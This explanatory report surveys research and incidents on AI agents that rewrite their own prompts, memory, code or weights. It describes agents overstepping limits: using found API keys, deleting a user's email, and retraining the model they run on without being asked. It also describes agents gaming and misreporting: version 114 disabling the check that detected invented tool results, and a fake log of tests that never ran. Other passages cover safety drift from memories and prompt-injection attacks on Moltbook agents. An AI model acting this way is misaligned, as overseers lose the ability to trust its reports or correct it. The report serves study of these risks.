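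The operator had by far the most control. They could read the agent's files and messages and could have turned off the virtual machine at any moment. They have not explained why they left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out.

The operator had taken some precautions, but mainly to protect themselves. The virtual machine kept the agent away from their personal data, and they gave it none of their own accounts. The agent still had a GitHub account and a blog, which it could use to harm a stranger. The operator later came forward voluntarily but never gave their name. Shambaugh had already called for rules that would make agents traceable to whoever runs them.

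### Agents that went against their users' wishes

MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to act without asking. Other people have had trouble with local agents they were trying to control.

*Rifling the drawers* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a user who spent a day testing a program called prime-agent. The program found the user's API keys for OpenAI and for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and started using them instead of the subscriptions the user had already paid for. An API key works like a password, but its owner is billed for each use, so this could have become expensive. The user couldn't find a proper way to turn it off.

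The wording of the complaint suggests that prime-agent's developers built in the search for keys, rather than the model deciding to look for them. Either way, this complicates oversight, because if one company suspends an agent's account, a program like this might carry on with another company's key that it finds on the same disk, without its operator doing anything.

Summer Yue had told her agent to wait for approval, but only in the conversation. Willison quotes her explanation that the conversation grew too long and OpenClaw compacted it, replacing earlier messages with a summary. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting email from her inbox. An instruction in SOUL.md or AGENTS.md would probably have survived, because OpenClaw adds those files to the prompt separately, but the agent can edit them.

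## Agents that rewrite and test their own code

An OpenClaw agent can rewrite its SOUL.md file without testing whether the new version works better. Researchers have built other agents that test each change to themselves and use the results to decide whether to keep it. Most of these are programming agents, since a scaffold is itself a program and a computer can grade programming tasks.

The gate is the part that decides whether to keep a change. When such an agent runs on a user's own computer, the gate may be the only check on its changes, so it matters what the gate can catch and whether the agent can tamper with it.

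### The loop

Most self-improving agents repeat the same four steps:

1. The agent reads records of its earlier attempts at some tasks and proposes a change to its own prompt, tools or code.
2. The program makes the change to a copy of the agent and runs the copy on a set of test tasks.
3. The gate looks at the results and keeps or discards the copy.
4. The program picks a version to start from and goes back to the first step.

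*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that at first could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. One version added a command that replaces a single passage and gives an error if the passage appears more than once. It also wrote tests for the new command. Many later versions built on this one.

### From proof to test scores

The idea of a program that improves its own code is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that searches for mathematical proofs about itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility, roughly how well it will do at its goal on average. A harmful change could meet this requirement only if the proof rested on a false assumption.

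Nobody found a practical way to build one. Zhang and colleagues explain the difficulty with the example of giving a coding agent a tool for running tests. Even this seemingly obvious improvement may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up. Whether it helps depends on the model's training and on the tasks, and nobody can prove much about either.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores to evaluate changes to its code. It starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each round it picks a version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and that version rewrites its own code. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well enough. The archive accepts any version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The researchers chose to keep low scorers because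 a change that lowers the score at first can turn out to be useful later. Twice in the lineage of the best agent, a version scored worse than the one before it.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, compared with 20% for the first version. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed, so the gains came from the scaffold. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved scaffold solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original.

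Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, took a simpler approach. Their agent, SICA, always uses the best version so far to write the next one. "Best" combines success with cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × success + 0.25 × (1 − cost ÷ $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time ÷ 300 seconds)

Success is scored from 0 to 1. An agent that solves every task for $5 and in 150 seconds gets 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.75. If an agent runs out of time on a task, it gets half marks.

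Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. Progress was uneven, with 47% in round 9 but only 27% in round 13. With so few tasks, luck can easily shift a score by seven percentage points, so a small difference between versions is weak evidence that one is better.

The formula doesn't measure safety. If SICA had a safety check that took 30 seconds per task, removing it would raise U by 0.025, as long as the agent still solved the same tasks. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the set that each version has to pass, which would help with whatever harms the tests cover.

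Both teams used hosted models, but the same method has since worked well with a model small enough to run at home. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the Polyglot score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only its scaffold. Earlier systems usually based each change on one failed attempt. Theirs also compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, and different agents' attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to tell a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake. Testing such a model with an ordinary scaffold could therefore greatly underestimate what it can do after months of self-modification on someone's computer.

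### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agent could not alter it. They had designed it for programming, and it worked badly for anything else. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure editable too. (Jenny Zhang was a lead author of both papers.)

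A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a single instruction, to modify any part of the code.

The team tested this on several kinds of task. In one, the agent predicted whether a scientific conference had accepted a paper. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, but the starting score is misleading because the first version gave answers in the wrong format. A better comparison is an existing hand-designed reviewer, which scored 63%.

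A more interesting result is that the hyperagents became better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had worked on paper reviews and robotics and gave them a new task, marking solutions to olympiad maths problems. They measured how much the score rose within 50 rounds, keeping the meta agent fixed during this test:

| Parts carried over from the earlier tasks | Gain in score (out of 1) |
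|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier tasks, hyperagents had written code to track their scores over time and built a memory of lessons from past versions. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown self-improvement that keeps accelerating.

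They also kept several things out of the agent's reach: the evaluator that scores each version, the task data, the underlying model and the number of rounds. In the main experiments, the agent could not change the rule for choosing which version to modify next either. That rule gives each version a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here a is the version's score, n is the number of working versions already made from it, and m is the average score of the top three versions. If m is 0.5 and n is 0, a version that scores 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, and one that scores 0.3 gets about 0.12. If n is 3 for the better version, its weight falls to 0.125, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen next.

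The researchers fixed these parts for safety, to prevent the agent from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. But they see this as a limitation and would like future versions to change more of themselves, including how the system evaluates them. That would remove an important safeguard unless a separate evaluator, which the agent could not edit, made the final decision.

### Rewriting OpenClaw's own code

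These systems started from small research agents. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to OpenClaw, which many people use every day. Personal agents that improve themselves usually change only text, such as skills and memory notes, but MOSS also changes the code that passes on messages and handles the results of commands.

MOSS starts by collecting conversations in which OpenClaw did badly, which it finds by scanning past sessions or through user complaints. A coding agent such as Claude Code then looks for the cause, plans a fix and writes it, and both the plan and the code are reviewed. MOSS runs the new version on the same requests, isolated from the user's data. If the results are better, it asks the user for permission to install the new version. After installation, it monitors the program for up to 90 seconds and restores the previous version if something is wrong.

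Cai and colleagues tested this on two office tasks, each in English and Chinese. The tasks were to check support tickets against their deadlines and to find out why restocking jobs were failing. OpenClaw had been giving incomplete answers, partly because it bundled several lookups into one command and the results came back mixed together. MOSS blocked such commands and added a hint about using the tools. The change added 177 lines across three files, and the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1.

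That is a large gain, but MOSS had used the same four tasks to find the problem, so the result is weak evidence of improvement on other requests. Only one of the four tasks had an average score that reached the pass mark of 0.75.

The researchers tested the safeguards even less. They set the system to give consent automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to accept the new code. The 90-second check only confirms that the program is running and responding, so a version that ignored an instruction to ask before deleting email would probably pass.

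### A loop on a single laptop

In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) ran the whole recursive self-improvement (RSI) loop on one laptop without any cloud calls, so no hosting company could have seen or stopped it.

The loop improved a prompt for compaction, which shortens long conversations. Compaction had lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval. In the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model shortened the conversations and an 8-billion-parameter model suggested better prompts for it. A fixed program checked whether the shortened text still contained particular items and rules, and gave it a score of up to 2.0.

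The original prompt scored 0.65. Wang and Kong did nine runs of 10 rounds each. Seven runs kept two or three edits and finished between 1.6 and 2.0. One kept a single edit and reached 1.325, and one kept none and finished at 0.825. The same prompt's score could vary by 0.3 to 0.4 between tests, so the run that kept no edits may not have improved at all, but the gains in the other eight are too large to be explained by this variation.

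On average, the loop took about 21 minutes for each edit it kept, or about 11 minutes excluding one run with server outages and another during which the laptop was busy with other work.

The laptop had 128 GB of memory, far more than most people have. But at 4 bits per weight, the two models would take up only about 6 GB together, so a more ordinary machine could probably run the same loop more slowly.

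Wang and Kong tested the loop on only one machine and one artificial task, and it could change only one prompt. It could not rewrite its own code or the gate, so it is a much weaker form of self-modification than Hyperagents. A person had also written a prompt that scored the full 2.0, so the researchers already knew that a prompt could reach that score.

### Telling an improvement from luck

The laptop loop worked only after Wang and Kong changed the gate's statistics. Earlier versions accepted nothing for 30 rounds in a row, even though some edits appeared to help. One problem was that the gate compared the old and new scores as two groups, so large differences in difficulty between tasks hid the smaller effect of an edit.

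They switched to a paired sign-flip test, which compares each task with itself. Suppose an agent tries a new prompt on five tasks:

| Task | Old score | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.4 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.2 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |

The differences add up to +1.2. If the new prompt had no effect, each difference would be due to chance and could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore totals the differences under all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of plus and minus signs. Only one combination, with five plus signs, gives a total as high as 1.2, so the probability of such a good result by luck is 1/32, or about 3%. This is below the gate's 5% limit, so the gate can keep the edit.

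If task B had become worse by 0.1 instead, the total would be +1.0. Two of the 32 combinations reach that, a probability of about 6%, so the gate would reject the edit. With only four tasks, the gate would reject every edit, even one that improved all four, because the lowest possible probability is 1/16, which is also about 6%.

Even if the test limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5%, a loop that tries 10 such edits has up to a 40% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An agent that runs every night for a year would accept quite a few. Wang and Kong reduced this risk by requiring improvements to be larger than the usual noise and by hiding some tasks from the model that proposed edits.

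### Fixed tests and language-model judges

Many tasks have no simple scoring rule, so developers often ask a language model to judge the results. MOSS uses one to decide whether a new version is better. Wang and Kong compared their fixed test with a 32-billion-parameter judge that ran on the same laptop. Over three trials, they gave both the test and the judge one real improvement and a total of 11 false ones. The false ones raised the true score little or not at all, but used flattering phrases, copied the wording of the marking criteria, or were otherwise designed to impress the judge.

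The fixed test kept the real improvement every time and never kept a false one. The judge kept 8 of the 11 false ones and never chose the real one. In the first trial, the real improvement raised the true score by 1.07, but the judge's rating fell slightly on a scale of 0 to 10. The flattering prompt raised the true score by only 0.13 but raised the judge's rating by 3 points.

This is good evidence against using a small local model as the only gate, but weaker evidence that fixed tests are safe. The researchers designed the false improvements to fool a judge, not the fixed test. The fixed test looks for particular pieces of text, so it might give a high score to a prompt that lists every name and number in a conversation but leaves out how they are related. The researchers also used only five different false improvements, which they repeated across trials.

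A fixed test also works only for things a program can measure. It can check whether a summary still contains an instruction, but it has no obvious way to score an edit to SOUL.md that makes an agent more stubborn. The options for such an edit are review by a judge that flattery can sway, review by a person, or no review.

### What a gate can guarantee

Passing a gate shows that an agent did well on particular tasks. It would be better to know how the agent will behave in general. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property.

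To see why, suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. Take any program P that deletes nothing, and write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if P finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes or runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

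Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A gate could also reject every change it cannot verify, as the Gödel machine would, and so never accept a bad one, but it would also reject most useful changes. Practical gates accept changes based on evidence, which is sometimes misleading.

The model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes produced false records of using a tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, describes how the model wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log then became part of the model's prompt, and the model continued as if the tests had passed.

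The researchers asked the system to stop the model from inventing tool results, and scored each version up to 2.0. The program added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool, and the score went down. One version made real progress and scored 1.67. Another, number 114, scored the full 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check no longer found any imitations even though the model could still invent tool results.

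The agent changed the evidence that the scoring code relied on, though it could not see the code and never edited it. Hiding the code did help, since the researchers saw more cheating when the agent could read it. But a secure gate also needs evidence from a source that the agent cannot alter, such as a separate program that records each command as it runs.

SICA's design was weaker in this respect because the agent could edit the code for its overseer and for two of the benchmarks. The overseer, a second language model, looked at the agent's work every 30 seconds and could stop it.

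An agent can weaken its own tests without trying to escape oversight. If an edit makes a test easier, the score goes up, and a loop that keeps high-scoring versions will tend to keep that edit. The agent then checks every later change against the easier test.

Protecting the gate from the agent is not enough if the tests are bad. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that corrupted test sets can contaminate later generations of an agent, and that the contamination often persists after further rounds with clean tests.

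Researchers caught version 114 because they kept a record of every change and read it. Home users can keep the same kind of record, but a loop that accepts an edit every 21 minutes could produce almost 70 edits a day, and few people would read them all.

The operator can also change the gate at any time. On a personal computer, keeping the gate out of the agent's reach depends on permissions that the operator sets and can remove.

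## Measured changes in safety as agents edit their memory and tools

An agent's edits to itself can each look harmless but together change its behaviour in a way nobody planned. A gate that scores only task performance will not catch this drift. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran some of the first tests of it in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results, which can happen without an attacker.

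Researchers looked for changes in safety in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows). In the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds improving how a coding agent worked, and the share of harmful code requests the agent refused fell from 36% to 6%. The new workflow wrote three answers and picked the best, which seemed harmless, but the selection step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, and for a harmful request this could be the more harmful one.

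In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on newer models and added an experiment with OpenClaw. Both teams worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory and shared several members, so results from other groups matter more than usual here.

### Learning from past successes

In the memory test, an agent received a list of its past jobs, including what it did and how people rated it, and then a new request. For example, a customer service agent's memories might show that customers gave high ratings after a refund. When the next customer asks a simple question, the agent offers a refund nobody requested. Shao and colleagues give a worse example, in which a medical agent told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing.

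Liu and colleagues tested 11 models on 40 cases, 10 in each of four fields. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each answer was unsafe. "Unsafe" included answers that harmed a business, such as needless refunds. These are the averages for all 11 models:

| Field | Unsafe answers without memories | Unsafe answers with memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
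| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

In customer service, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers without memories and 10 out of 10 with them. Nine other models reached 90% or 100% unsafe answers. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memories.

Luck could hardly explain a change from 0 to 10 out of 10, even with only ten cases per field. Smaller differences are much weaker evidence, because each case changes the score by 10 percentage points. Claude's perfect score also doesn't rule out occasional unsafe answers. A model that gave them 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 40 independent cases (0.93⁴⁰).

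The sales figures are harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues found no unsafe answers without memories, but in Liu and colleagues' newer tests, every model except Claude gave unsafe answers in at least 40% of sales cases. The newer models may sell more aggressively, or the judge may have counted ordinary salesmanship as unsafe. Shao and colleagues used both a human and an AI judge, whereas Liu and colleagues used only an AI judge.

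A more serious limitation is that each case came with a ready-made list of experiences, so the experiment shows what agents do with a biased memory but not how often they would acquire one.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent that built up its own memory over 100 rounds, and gave it the same kind of safety test every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently agreed to an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single simulation, but it suggests that weeks of good behaviour may be poor evidence that an agent will behave well the following week.

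### Independent tests of the memory result

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. In its experiments, agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, such as using websites, and then received harmful requests. All seven models became less safe on all three sets of test tasks. On one set, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before it had any memories and 50% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23%.

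Prompt length alone can affect a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Claude's rate went back to 17% and GPT-4o's to 38%, which is good evidence that the memories' content was responsible. The memories described how to complete tasks and contained nothing about when to refuse. Giving an agent more of them at once made it less safe, even though each was harmless. When agents kept adding memories as they worked, their safety fell early and did not recover.

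These increases are much smaller than the jump from 0% to 100% but are probably a better guide to ordinary use because the agents' memories came from their own work.

How an agent chooses which memories to keep could make this worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a system that keeps whatever helped with past tasks will tend to lose its safety notes. For example, a note never to email a particular client doesn't help the agent finish a task, so the agent may delete it and have no record of the rule.

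User reactions also affect safety. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 191 cases over three rounds, giving them memories that mixed good and misleading advice. By the third round, the average share of unsafe answers was 80%, or 88% when simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. The study's AI judge matched human labels on about 96% of the 50 answers checked.

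However, memory explains only some of these failures. When Xie and colleagues ran two of the models without memory, the models became considerably safer on questions asking for advice but did about as badly as before on tasks that involved tools. Qwen3-32B, for example, was unsafe in 89% of third-round cases with or without memory.

### Reusing tools and adopting outside code

In the first of two tests of tools, Liu and colleagues had an agent write and save a tool for a harmless task, then gave it a similar task in which a carelessly written tool could do harm. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool for removing personal details from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postcodes that could help identify patients.

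Across 25 such cases, the rate at which models reused their own tools unsafely ranged from 24% (GPT-5.2) to 56% (Gemini 3 Pro). These rates represent 6 and 14 cases, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. Claude's rate was 40%, so its resistance to biased memories did not carry over to tools.

In the second test, the agent found an online software project that contained hidden malicious code. Across 371 cases, the models adopted the code between 82% and 95% of the time. This result is stronger evidence than the others because it covers many more cases, and because an AI judge can more easily tell whether an agent refused than whether advice was unsafe.

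Liu and colleagues report that both rates were zero before self-modification. This is weak evidence about the agents' earlier judgement, because an agent with no saved tools cannot reuse one unsafely, and an agent that never looks for outside code cannot adopt a malicious project.

The second test is also weak evidence of drift, because an agent could make this mistake on its first day. But the mistake could have lasting effects, since a malicious tool that the agent saves will still be available the next time it has a similar task.

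### What safety reminders achieve

The simplest remedy is to add a reminder to the agent's prompt. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and to make their own decisions. This reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 72% to 51%.

Liu and colleagues found that the reminder brought a smaller improvement, with the average rate of unsafe answers across all models and fields falling from 66% to 53%. The rate fell from 81% to 54% in sales, but only from 89% to 80% in customer service. GPT-5.2 stopped giving unsafe answers in sales but still gave them in every customer service case. For two models, Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B, the rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%. That is a difference of only two cases, so the reminder may not have caused it.

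For tools, the reminder told agents that code they had written or downloaded might be unsafe. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Open weights | Adopted malicious code, before and after the reminder | Reused own tools unsafely, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 86% → 3% | 40% → 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 95% → 3% | 56% → 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 84% → 21% | 24% → 20% |
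| GLM-4.7 | Yes | 93% → 60% | 44% → 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Yes | 82% → 66% | 52% → 48% |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 88% → 87% | 40% → 52% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Yes | 89% → 89% | 52% → 44% |

Three other closed models still adopted malicious code in 65% to 83% of cases, so closed weights don't guarantee that a reminder will work. But none of the open-weight models fell below 60%. Seed-OSS-36B, the only one of the 11 models that would fit on a single gaming graphics card, adopted malicious code just as often with the reminder as without it. People who run agents entirely at home therefore have little reason to rely on a reminder, although results from one small model from 2025 may not hold for others.

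Other remedies also have drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful requests, which made agents safer but also made them fail more often at harmless tasks. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading memories and, for advice questions, a web search to check them. In the first round of advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67% of the time with no help, 46% with a safety prompt, and 19% with the tools. This was one of the largest improvements, though the tools usually helped other models too. But correcting memories is itself a form of self-modification, and most models became worse at spotting misleading memories over successive rounds.

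### Forty-eight hours on Moltbook

Liu and colleagues' OpenClaw experiment had a more encouraging result. They let agents read and post on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents ran on four models, and each started with one of three SOUL.md files, whose instructions ranged from trusting everyone to checking everything.

The agents kept what they learned in six places: the current conversation, new text files, logs, Python code, skills and SOUL.md. The less capable models mostly read posts without changing their own files, while MiniMax-M2.1 edited its SOUL.md extensively. Agents that started with the strictest SOUL.md usually didn't edit it. This suggests that the initial SOUL.md affects how much an agent later rewrites the file, as well as how the agent behaves at the start.

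The researchers then tested whether the edits had made agents easier to hijack. They used 30 web pages containing instructions meant to take control of an agent, and counted how many attacks succeeded with the original SOUL.md and with an edited one:

| Model | Original file | Edited file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 (37%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
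| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 (23%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

Fewer attacks succeeded against each of the four models. Liu and colleagues think this happened because Moltbook had so many posts about security. Among the 100 most popular posts, they counted 34 about safety and 12 about attacks. They give the total as 38%, which would make sense only if some posts counted as both. In random samples of 100 posts, each topic made up about 12%. They suspect that people had interfered with the site's content, and that the agents became warier from reading it.

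### How far to trust the Moltbook result

For two of the models, the whole improvement was one fewer successful attack, which could easily be chance. Even the largest improvement, six fewer successful attacks on Qwen3-32B, is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give only the totals, which don't show whether any new attacks succeeded. If none did, the probability of this result happening by luck would be 1/64, or about 2%. If ten attacks stopped working and four new ones succeeded, the probability of a result at least that good would be about 9%.

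The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all four used the same edited file. MiniMax-M2.1 wrote that file, starting from the moderately cautious version. One agent's edits may therefore have helped four models, but the experiment doesn't show that Qwen3-32B became safer by editing its own file. Another MiniMax agent might also have written something different.

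The researchers tested only the changes to SOUL.md, because changes in the other five places were hard to reproduce. New skills or code could have made the agents less safe without affecting these scores. The test also measured resistance to hijacking, which an agent might learn from posts about attacks. It did not measure whether the agents had become more argumentative, less honest or more willing to carry out harmful requests from their own users.

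The explanation about security talk is plausible, and *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) gives it some support, since it found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced norms. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by giving some agents a version of Moltbook without the security posts. MiniMax-M2.1 might have written a more cautious file regardless of what it read, because its developers had already trained it to be careful.

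*MicroVerse* (2026), which describes a simulation of 25 agents that could revise their own stated values, raises a similar problem. An agent that started out ruthless might later add a rule about helping others, but the experiment could not show whether the change came from the model's original training, the scarcity of water in the simulated world, or repeated reminders of how the agent had started.

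### Which way agents drift

The memory and Moltbook results point in opposite directions, but both could arise because agents tend to act on what they store. Memories of completed tasks make them more willing to act, while warnings about attacks can make them more careful.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that what an agent reads affects its later behavior. The researchers put false claims on a private copy of Moltbook and let OpenClaw agents read them during routine background checks. When a user later asked an agent to save useful findings, it saved the false claim 91% of the time, and in a new conversation it gave misleading advice 76% of the time. When only one post in 20 was false, these figures fell to 29% and 18%. When nobody asked the agent to save anything, no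 false claims entered its long-term memory.

The personality set in an agent's SOUL.md also made a difference. In a single-conversation test, false claims misled agents with a bold personality 61% of the time and agents with a sceptical one 17% of the time. This result fits the finding that a strict file limited later changes. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models may behave differently.

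A more pessimistic view comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They argue that a group of agents that keeps learning only from itself will become less safe. Part of their argument is an inequality:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here π* stands for human standards of safety, Θₜ is the state of the agents after t rounds, and I measures how much information one contains about the other. Without outside correction, agents cannot gain information about human standards. But the inequality allows the amount of information to stay the same, so it does not by itself prove that safety must decline.

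A second argument is that rare behaviour can disappear by chance. If an agent refuses in one of every 1,000 outputs, and the group retrains on 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that the samples contain no refusals (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That round of training would then do nothing to preserve refusals. In experiments with small groups of Qwen3-8B agents, safety and truthfulness both declined over 20 rounds. Agents that only built up memories became unsafe more slowly than agents that retrained their models, but lost truthfulness faster.

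Wang and colleagues also cite as evidence Moltbook posts in which agents encouraged one another's dangerous ideas. They selected these examples, so the posts show that such exchanges happen but not how common they are. Moltbook is also a poor example of an isolated group if Liu and colleagues are right that people influenced its content.

The evidence that storing successful work makes agents less safe is fairly strong, because separate teams found this effect with different models and tasks. The evidence that agents can also become safer is weaker and concerns only one kind of attack. Nobody has shown that self-modification always makes agents safer or always makes them less safe. The experiments lasted days or a few hundred steps and used tasks chosen by researchers, so they don't show how much an agent's safety would change after a year of handling someone's email and errands.

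Operators could measure changes in their own agents' safety by saving a set of test requests and repeating them every month. The tests would have to be kept where the agent could not access them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete record of edits can miss drift if the rule for accepting edits has changed too. Checking files would not be enough either, because an agent's behavior could change during a long session without any edits. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that many models changed how they wrote and described themselves during long coding sessions, and that shortening the conversation did not reliably reverse this.

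## A coding agent that retrained its own model

An agent that edits its memory or its SOUL.md file still runs on the same model as before. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), Irregular, a firm that tests models' cybersecurity for leading AI companies, described a coding agent that replaced its own model. The agent was told only to fix an application's wrong answers, but it retrained the model behind the application. The agent also ran on that model, so later copies of it ran on the retrained version.

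### One model with two jobs

Irregular self-hosted an open-weight model. One copy powered the coding agent and another powered the application the agent maintained, and both loaded their weights from the same file. People who run their own models have good reason to share one model between programs. A gaming card that can hold one 27-billion-parameter model can't hold a second, so a home user's email agent and translation tool might well use the same one.

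The application turned plain requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. If a user asked for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09, the right answer was:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

No model could have learned kelp from the internet, and the application scored 0% on a set of test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request didn't mention training, weights or deployment (putting a new version into service). The agent had access to the application's code, some tests, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model.

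The agent decided that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself.

Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification", a term it reserves for changes to a deployed model that nobody explicitly requested. The term applies even if the agent had no intention of changing itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts an agent as self-evolving only if its changes make it better at later coding work. Irregular's agent might not qualify, because it changed itself as a by-product of repairing an application. A rule against unsupervised self-improvement could miss a case like this.

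### How fine-tuning works

Most of a model's knowledge comes from one long, expensive training run on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning briefly continues the training on a much smaller set of examples. In the University of Virginia's *A Hands-On Exercise for Graduate AI Agents Course*, students fine-tune a small model to turn questions into database queries, a task similar to the kelp task. Each example contains a question, a description of the database table and the correct query. The students try the model before training it so they can see what the training changes.

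For each example, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a loss, which is high when the model thought the correct token was unlikely:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. The program works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for many examples until the model usually produces the right query.

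The model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on kelp can also change how it writes an email or responds to a harmful request. The loss wouldn't show these changes because it is calculated only on the training examples.

Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model, typically about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

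W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. B could be a 4,000 by 32 table and A a 32 by 4,000 table, which together contain 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Many home computers that can run a small model can also fine-tune it this way. Deleting B and A restores the old model, unless the agent has merged them into the weights and deleted the original file.

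### What made retraining more likely

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix within the application itself. For kelp, that fix might be adding a page of grammar rules to the application's prompt.

The model's ability also mattered. Irregular found that capable models came up with fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular's executive summary describes these differences without giving percentages, so it is better evidence that agents can do this than of how often they would.

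Agents proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it, which isn't surprising because an update takes four steps. The agent has to put together examples, run the training, check the result and switch the service to the new model. If it got each step right 80% of the time, it would complete the update only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

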